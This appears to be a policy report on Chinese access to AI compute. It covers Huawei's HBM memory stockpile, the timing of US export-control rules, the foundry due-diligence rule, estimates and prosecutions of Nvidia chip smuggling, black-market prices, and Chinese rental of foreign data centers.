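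Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short of memory sooner, by the end of 2025. Their production figures include more than twice as many 910Bs as Epoch subtracts from the stockpile. If all the chips they count for 2024 and 2025 used stockpiled memory, under 600,000 stacks would have remained at the end of 2025, enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. The date of the shortage therefore depends on how much of the memory arrived early enough to go into chips made in 2024, which neither source establishes.

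Nobody has published a count of Huawei's remaining memory, but reports from 2026 are consistent with a stockpile that was running out. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers had taken all the available 910Cs. The price of a 910C board had risen by more than a fifth since January, according to TrendForce. Strong demand could explain both the sellout and the price rise even if Huawei still had memory in stock.

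More direct evidence of a shortage came in November. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. But most of the stockpile was HBM2E, an older type, so a shortage of HBM3E doesn't prove that the stockpile is gone. The origin of the own-brand Huawei HBM that Downing describes is also unknown.

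The memory stockpile was most likely used up, or nearly so, by autumn 2026. In Epoch's model, Huawei uses the last of it that year. The 280,000 910Cs made with that memory would provide the equivalent of about 215,000 H100s, a quarter of the output Epoch forecasts for Huawei in 2026. Huawei would need another source of memory to make that many again in 2027.

### Buying before the deadline

Chinese buyers had more time to prepare for the HBM controls than the official four-week window in December 2024, because US officials and the press had signaled the controls for months. Chinese chipmakers also stockpiled tools ahead of expected restrictions. Patel and colleagues report that the memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List. The US did not list it, so CXMT had the stockpile and could still buy more tools.

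Differences between allied countries create longer windows for stockpiling. The US usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its equipment rules because both countries have their own controls. But they often adopt matching rules six months later or not at all, and until they do, Chinese factories can place rush orders with Japanese suppliers while American suppliers cannot sell to them. Patel and colleagues found that many important suppliers got well over 40% of their revenue from China. They also note that Japan and the Netherlands have no matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted tool can still reach China through a third country.

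A suspended rule has a similar effect. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but that November it suspended the change for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, affiliates that are not listed themselves can still buy goods that the new rule would deny them, and they know when the suspension may end.

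BIS has allowed less time in some later rules. It filed its rule on remote access and chip fabrication on November 16, 2026, and put it into force on November 19. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day exemption that covers only qualifying shipments already in transit. At the December 2024 pace, Samsung could have shipped about 720,000 HBM stacks in three days instead of 7 million in four weeks. But a short deadline can't prevent purchases based on earlier rumors.

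### The foundry due-diligence rule

Foundries relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told them to investigate orders for products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes several gaps that remained. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the performance limits. A customer can also order a smaller die and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts may prevent a foundry from examining the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

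The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that a logic chip is a restricted data-center chip if the foundry makes it with a 16/14nm or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. The foundry then has to meet the license requirements for such chips unless one of these conditions applies:

- The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer is "authorized", which requires a headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, no parent company in China, and quarterly reports from the foundry to BIS.
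- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a US-approved list packages the chip and confirms the same limit.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the main change as more direct oversight by BIS, whereas foundries had previously relied on their customers' statements.

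A die's transistor count is its area multiplied by the transistor density of the process. A 910C die measures about 666 mm², so it exceeds 30 billion transistors at any density above 45 million per mm². TSMC's N6, a later version of its 7nm process, fits 108 million per mm². A foundry could therefore tell from the die's size that an order like Huawei's needed a license, whatever the customer said about it. A Chinese front company also could not have qualified as an authorized designer.

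Other designers have had more time to adjust. Authorized status was originally due to become temporary on April 13, 2026, after which it would last only 180 days from the date a company applied for full approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the change to December 31, partly to give the agency more time to process applications.

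The rule may not have ended proxy fabrication. Eight months after it took effect, Patel and colleagues believed that TSMC was still making network chips for Huawei through shell companies, and that Huawei had obtained server processors made with TSMC's 5nm process. Such chips help Huawei indirectly by leaving more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. The transistor limit would not necessarily catch them, because it flags large chips, not hidden buyers.

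The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduces the ways around the presumption for designers in places that need a US license to import advanced AI chips, which now include Malaysia and Singapore. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026) describes the aim as stopping Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries, and reports fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business.

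### How long stored tools would last

Tool stockpiles matter mainly if foreign suppliers stop selling and servicing equipment in China. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Huawei's network of chip factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year. They thought that if the US required a license for the sale or service of any tool with American content, expansion could halt immediately and existing factories could be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months.

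That forecast is about a near-complete cutoff, which has not happened. Under the narrower rules in force in 2024, US citizens and companies could not service equipment in restricted Chinese factories, yet SMIC's advanced capacity kept growing. As long as some foreign suppliers remain, stored tools can probably support production for much longer than six months.

### What stockpiling costs

Stockpiling memory early is fairly cheap. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes cost about $3.1 billion. With a 5% annual cost of capital, holding the memory for a year adds about $12 per stack, or $96 per 910C. Buying the same memory later at triple the price would add $480 per stack, or $3,840 per 910C, which comes to $4,800 per working chip if 80% of packages work.

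Obsolescence is a bigger problem, because Huawei's 950DT can't use the stockpiled 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks. The chip has room for four stacks and needs faster memory than HBM2E, and even its smaller version requires 24 gigabytes per stack. To use up the old stacks, Huawei has to keep making the 910C, which needs larger dies and about three times as much energy per generated token as the 950DT.

Parts can also sit idle for lack of another component. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 370,000 more than it did. If these additional chips were all 910Cs, which use two dies each, the 740,000 unused dies cost about $126 million at TSMC's price or $463 million at SMIC's. For 2026, they expected a much larger gap. Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, but about 300,000 with only Chinese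 HBM.

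## How many banned chips are smuggled into China, and at what price?

Smugglers had probably moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, more than the 460,000 or so that ChinaTalk counted as legal purchases. The smuggling estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a wide 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Chinese buyers paid about $50,000 per H100e in 2024 and roughly $23,000 to $35,000 in 2025, as more of the chips came from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation.

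### From the server maker to the Chinese buyer

Most known cases begin with what looks like an ordinary sale. Server makers such as the American company Supermicro build Nvidia's chips into servers, typically eight to a machine. A company in Southeast Asia or Taiwan orders the servers, supposedly for its own data center, and brokers send them on to China. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* describes goods passing through several countries and front companies with false papers and labels. In China, resellers can look for customers fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling or receiving the chips, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a Financial Times investigation.

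Until the US extended its license requirements to much of Southeast Asia in November 2026, the main obstacle to smuggling chips through the region was the sellers' own checks. Server makers mostly had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in Singapore or Bangkok was genuine.

A case in Taiwan shows how a seller can follow its procedures and still fail to identify the real customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* relays the prosecutors' account from the trade newspaper Digitimes. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold servers with Nvidia's B300 chip only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to re-export them, and large orders required an inspection. Flying Tiger Tech, a server trading company, allegedly obtained approval and ordered 130 servers, supposedly for use in Taiwan. The order went through an authorized distributor, so Supermicro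 did not examine the end use itself. The nine people charged include one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

Inspectors see only what is in a building on the day of the visit. In the largest US case, prosecutors allege that the defendants falsified records and showed auditors dummy servers in place of the real ones.

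A simpler check would be whether the buyer could use what it ordered. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, looks at OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Grunewald finds that in most of the known cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need, and gets them. A seller that turned such a customer away would lose a large sale, so it has a commercial reason not to ask.

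### The main cases and their legal status

In March 2026, federal agents arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). Prosecutors charged him, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia.

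Sun pleaded guilty in October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*) and will be sentenced in September 2027. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

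The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Supermicro sold to the Southeast Asian company, some of which may not have reached China. The indictment gives a specific figure for deliveries to China only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million arrived, though it alleges that most of the other servers went there too. Sun's plea confirms that there was a smuggling scheme, but not how many chips it delivered.

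The evidence against Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is weaker. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. But of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited, two told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the US Justice Department is investigating. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

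A larger allegation followed in November 2026, when The Information reported that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. Grunewald attributes the claim to two people who know her. Faisal (2026), in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network*, attributes the same figures to US officials and adds that no charges against her have been reported. Bloomberg also found evidence of smuggled chips at companies linked to her, according to Moon (2026), in *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 chips Megaspeed had bought.

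The table lists these cases and several smaller ones. Quantities are allegations unless the last column mentions a guilty plea.

| Case | Quantity | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (US) | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang has not appeared |
| Hao Global (US) | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal; Hsu was awaiting sentencing in January 2026 |
| Janford (US) | 400 A100s exported, two later shipments stopped | Four people charged by November 2025 |
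| California man (US) | Servers worth $300 million | Charged around the start of October 2026 |
| Flying Tiger Tech (Taiwan) | 130 B300 servers ordered | Nine people charged in August 2026 |
| Aperia (Singapore) | 10,000 chips worth $250 million | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed (Singapore) | Up to 50,000 chips | Under US investigation; company denies smuggling |

In the Hao Global case, the US Department of Justice also held two other people, Yuan and Gong, on criminal complaints, which are accusations, not convictions. In the Janford case, a company that presented itself as a real estate business allegedly exported the A100s (Fortune, 2025). Law enforcement disrupted the later shipments, including ten supercomputers with H100s and another 50 H200s.

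Guilty pleas confirm little of the alleged smuggling volume. Epoch counts about 282,000 H100e in alleged cases through 2025. The only quantity in the table that a plea deal supports is Hao Global's 1,776 chips, which is 0.6% of that total.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch estimates the total in two ways. One starts from chips that left the legal supply chain (diversion), and the other from chips on sale in China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two results should be about the same.

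On the diversion side, Epoch lists the known cases, reduces them for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has been detected:

total = alleged H100e × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch's discounts differ by case. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

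| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro: three quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: half of 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 |
| Total | 190,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy discount | 152,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 24.5% | 620,000 |

Epoch's own median for this side is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It differs from the rough result because Epoch runs a simulation that repeatedly draws every input at random from its range.

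The detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Dividing the same 152,000 H100e by a rate of 80% gives a total of 190,000, and dividing by 10% gives 1.5 million, which is almost exactly Epoch's range. Epoch gives the rate as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

There is no direct evidence for any of these detection rates. Epoch chose a median near 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, of which about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, of which 33% is. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable for a company with invoices and auditors but less convincing for small traders who carry a few dozen chips at a time, though these traders probably account for little of the volume.

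The resale side uses a different formula:

total = number of sellers × chips sold per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that sellers handle

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Epoch starts from these counts and assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that sellers handle 82% of smuggled chips and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000.

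For 2025, Epoch widens its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger sellers during the months when the US blocked sales of the H20. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

These inputs leave the total very uncertain. For 2024 alone, multiplying their low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying their high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch's median estimate for the resale side, covering both years, is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

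Epoch combines the diversion and resale estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because its cases include specific quantities. The resulting estimate of 660,000 is closer to the resale median than you would expect from the weights, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values that pulls up the average.

Averaging also narrows the range, because a very low draw from one side rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either side's. This would be justified if the two sides' errors were unrelated, but both sides rely heavily on Epoch's judgment and on news coverage, so a total below 290,000 is probably somewhat more likely than the stated range implies.

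The reports from November 2026 suggest that Epoch's estimate may be too low. If the network around Alice Huang really moved 240,000 chips, that is more than half of the 466,000 that Epoch estimates were smuggled in total through 2025. Adding these chips to Epoch's list would bring the alleged total to between 411,000 and 522,000 H100e, depending on how much they overlap with the Megaspeed case. If Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e were right, 62% to 79% of all smuggling would have been detected, compared with Epoch's central assumption of 25%. Some of the shipments may date from 2026 or never have happened. But if most took place by the end of 2025, either detection is much better than Epoch assumed or the true total is higher than its median.

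### Why the estimates differ

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk used their figure to project 2025. Epoch compares these with its own medians, which don't add up exactly across years:

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
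| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's total in H100e is 47% higher. About half of the gap is because Epoch counts more chips, and the rest is because it assumes faster ones. For 2024, Epoch assumes that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, which includes more A100s, each counted as about a third of an H100. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

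The Financial Times reported that the B200, a Blackwell chip, had become the most popular and available model on the Chinese black market, which supports Epoch's assumption about 2025. The Supermicro indictment also describes B200 shipments from April 2025. But if the chips in the Alice Huang network were mostly H100s and H200s, as The Information reported, the average smuggled chip may have been slower than Epoch assumes.

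All three estimates are well within each other's ranges, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they share sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took the number of sellers and most of its data on sales per seller from the same CNAS study. Only the diversion side of Epoch's estimate adds new evidence. The CNAS range for 2024 was also very wide, at 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

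### Checking against trade data and public records

Customs statistics provide a partial check that doesn't rely on guesses about how much smuggling is detected. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

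Smuggling would explain why the two sides disagree. An exporter in Malaysia has to hide restricted servers from customs, while an importer in China can declare them accurately. Malaysian customs found such false declarations twice in 2026. In June it seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million that were labeled as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that the shipper had declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

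The $3.2 billion difference would buy 128,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100e, a typical manufacturer's price for servers with H100s, or about 181,000 at $17,700, the value per H100e in the Supermicro case. One route through one country would then account for a fifth to a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. Other known cases went through Thailand, Singapore and Taiwan, so a total of several hundred thousand H100e is plausible.

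The trade gap has other possible causes, though. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures as a Malaysian import without appearing in Malaysia's as an export to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. But the gap leaves out any chips that importers declared as something else on arrival in China.

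C4ADS looked for individual transactions and found far smaller amounts. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. The average was $268,000 per shipment, about the price of a single server. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* documents another 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. One state institute bought four A100s through a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

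The 56 chips C4ADS counted are about 0.01% of Epoch's estimated total, but the two findings are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips named in public documents, and large commercial buyers don't publish their contracts. Its records show that ordinary public institutions could get restricted chips, but reveal very little about the total volume.

Some of the chips may also have left China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. None of the estimates subtracts such exports.

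### What buyers pay

Most reported sums are for complete servers, so the price per chip includes a share of the cost of the processors, memory and casing around it. The table gives each sum per chip and per H100e. Manufacturer prices are what the server maker charged, and resale prices are what buyers or traders paid on the black market.

| Case | Kind of price | Per chip | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
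| More than 2,000 chips, April 2024 | Resale | $51,500 | $51,500 |
| 2,400 chips, broker "William" | Resale | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 4,800 chips, broker "Mike" | Resale | $47,900 | $47,900 |
| About 24,000 chips, April to July 2025 | Resale | $41,700 | $22,700 |
| Supermicro, about 80,000 chips | Manufacturer | $31,300 | $17,700 |
| Megaspeed, 50,000 missing chips | Manufacturer | $34,000 | $15,300 |
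| Alice Huang network, 240,000 chips | Reported value | $31,300 | About $31,300 |

The first row is a $103 million sale of servers that a trader documented for the New York Times, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. The manufacturer would have charged about $50 million for the same servers, so the markup was about 100%. Mike's customers paid a markup of only 28%. Epoch considers 50% to 100% typical.

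The fourth row covers the $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times found after the US blocked the H20. The price of $22,700 per H100e is less reliable than it looks, because Epoch appears to have calculated the number of chips from the dollar total and an assumed mix with 55% B200s, and a different mix would give a different price.

The Supermicro case gives another estimate of the 2025 price. Adding Epoch's usual markup to $17,700 gives $26,600 to $35,500 per H100e. The Financial Times figure implies a markup of only 28% over the same base, similar to Mike's. Buyers who could get Blackwell servers in 2025 therefore probably paid $23,000 to $35,000 per H100e. The price per chip was only slightly lower than in 2024, but the price per H100e was much lower because each Blackwell chip replaces about two and a half H100s.

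Buyers of older chips or smaller lots paid more for the same computing power. The Chinese universities paid an average of about $30,400 per chip, and their orders included A100s. A buyer who paid that much for an A100 would have paid around $96,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e).

The available figures for 2026 are customs values, not black-market prices. In June, Malaysia seized 72 servers valued at 52.9 million ringgit, or about 735,000 ringgit each. That is very roughly $180,000 per server, or $23,000 per chip if each server held eight. This can't be converted into H100e without knowing the chip model. A server with eight chips at the mid-2025 resale price would have cost about $334,000, so the customs value probably reflects what the goods cost abroad more closely than what a Chinese buyer would have paid.

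### How useful smuggled servers are

Smuggled chips work as well as legally sold ones, but the buyer can't count on the manufacturer's warranty, replacement parts or technical help. The added cost depends on how often chips fail. If 5% failed each year and the owner had to replace each one at full price, replacements over three years would add about 15% to the purchase cost, or $4,500 per H100e at a purchase price of $30,000. Local repair would lower that cost, while long waits for smuggled spare parts would raise it, because one failed chip can interrupt a training run on thousands of others.

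Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described one order of 2,000. At a third of peak speed, 300 H100s would need almost six years for a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the size of the earlier 400-billion-parameter example. Lots this small are better suited to inference, fine-tuning and experiments.

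A data center could build a larger cluster by combining many orders. In July 2025 Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers, an average of around 3,200 per site. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could finish the same run in about 200 days, and one of 3,200 B200s in about 80. The companies may never have obtained some of these chips.

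A large cluster also needs fast switches to connect its servers, and the US restricts exports of these switches too. C4ADS found an Nvidia switch of this kind in a contract awarded by a Peking University hospital, so Chinese buyers do obtain them. But a buyer who wants to train a large model has to find enough switches and chips. The chips should preferably be of the same generation, because a training run that mixes fast and slow chips generally runs at the speed of the slow ones.

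A developer that can't assemble such a cluster may still be able to rent one inside China. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites. The distributor had bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

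## How much compute do Chinese companies rent abroad, and at what price?

Chinese companies probably had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in foreign data centers in April 2026, more than they got through any other route. This estimate comes from ChinaTalk, which gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, or roughly $17,000 a year. Renting was legal until November 19, 2026, when the United States began requiring licenses for chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than about 758 H100s' worth of compute.

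### Rented chips, dedicated clusters and subsidiaries

A Chinese company can rent chips from a general cloud, which serves many customers and bills by the hour, month or year. It can also have a foreign partner buy chips and build a cluster for it alone, usually under a contract of several years. Or it can set up a subsidiary abroad that buys its own chips. US rules have treated this last route differently from the other two because the chips belong to a Chinese company instead of a cloud or foreign partner.

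In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to US export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to a client note from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreign company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese customer that was not allowed to buy them. Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States, as Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out. Rentals had no volume limit either, whereas licenses for the H200 reportedly allow each Chinese customer 75,000 chips, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

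On November 17, 2023, the US began requiring a license to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including subsidiaries operating abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved most of this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have capped most countries' chip imports at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters could not tell whether the older requirement for subsidiaries had lapsed with it.

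BIS answered after a year with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, which states that the requirement had applied all along. But the guidance lets genuine data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they have "until further notice." Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* adds that an exporter can now break the rule without knowing that its customer has a Chinese parent. The 2023 version applied only to exporters who knew this.

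| Period | Renting from a foreign provider | Chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 17, 2023 | Legal | No license requirement based on headquarters |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | Legal | License required |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | Legal | License required according to BIS, but exporters were unsure |
| June to November 18, 2026 | Legal | License required, existing chips may stay in use |
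| From November 19, 2026 | License required for chips above a threshold | License required |

Accounts differ on what the guidance changed. A BIS spokesperson said it clarified rules in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) describes it as closing a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created. If BIS is right, any unlicensed sales to subsidiaries during that year were illegal, yet the buyers are allowed to keep running the chips, a concession highlighted in FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank.

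The number of chips that subsidiaries bought that year is unclear. Tom's Hardware relays a claim of hundreds of thousands, and suggests that such purchases could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. If subsidiaries bought 200,000 Blackwells, they would have the compute of about 500,000 H100s, or half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all remote access. But US cloud companies were also investing heavily in Malaysia, and smugglers used it as a transit country, so we can't tell from the rise in shipments who bought the chips.

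### The known projects

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to be the largest Chinese user of compute abroad. Its main partner is the US cloud company Oracle, in the Malaysian state of Johor. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Powering Southeast Asia’s data center boom* calls the deal "multibillion-dollar" without giving an exact value. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* places both companies at Sedenak Tech Park in Kulai. ChinaTalk calls the ByteDance-Oracle cluster the biggest variable in its estimate.

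Another campus in Johor gives an idea of the scale that is possible there. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates its capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements:

| Date | Compute | Power for computing equipment | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 34,000 H100e | 50 megawatts | $1.9 billion |
| January 2026 | 282,000 H100e | 240 megawatts | $9.1 billion |
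| October 2026 | 584,000 H100e | 473 megawatts | $17.9 billion |

The Nusajaya campus is almost as large as Google's Pryor site in Oklahoma, which has 637,000 H100 equivalents and ranks fifth in the world in Epoch AI's data. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips there, so the campus can't be counted as ByteDance's. The last step is also partly a forecast, because the final four buildings still looked unfinished in April and Epoch assumed three more months of construction and another three to reach full capacity.

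ByteDance also uses a smaller provider in Malaysia, Aolani Cloud. Investors set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and it has leased servers with H100s to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Aolani says it follows all export rules and that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim to them. An Nvidia spokesman told the Journal that the rules allow such clouds "by design."

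In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, equivalent to about 5,750 H100s. Tan describes both deals and reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations have sought restricted US technology through foreign clouds.

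Alibaba has trained models in Southeast Asia too. TechSpot reports that Chinese labs steadily moved training to foreign clusters after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. They leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for customers who wanted the best hardware and had to follow the export rules.

### From known projects to a total

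Together, Tencent's and INF Tech's deals come to about 43,000 H100e, or 4% of ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000. The rest depends on guesses about projects whose size is not public. ChinaTalk set a range for each large project by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. It added ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. As in the smuggling estimates, a simulation combined the ranges.

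ChinaTalk's estimate includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad themselves, as well as rented compute. The estimate is weakest for neoclouds, because ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking them for compute but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest US cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none disclosed it.

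King approaches the question from the other end and asks how much compute is available to rent at all:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute | 16 million |
| Without the cloud compute that US frontier labs use | 11 million |
| After sorting the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "other" | 9 million |

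Chinese companies could rent 9 million H100e only if nobody else rented any of this compute, so the true maximum is much lower. King's lower figure, 670,000 H100e, comes from reported rentals, and King thinks it is probably close to the real number if the reports are accurate. That figure is 7% of the rentable compute, while ChinaTalk's median is 11%.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on press reports about many of the same projects. ChinaTalk's allowance for undiscovered rentals could explain most of the difference. Both estimates date from spring 2026, and capacity in the region has grown since. Nusajaya alone added about 300,000 H100e between April and October. If Chinese companies rented all of that, ChinaTalk's total would rise by 29%.

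### What renting costs

Cloud providers usually quote a price per chip-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so

yearly cost per H100e = price per H100e-hour × 8,760

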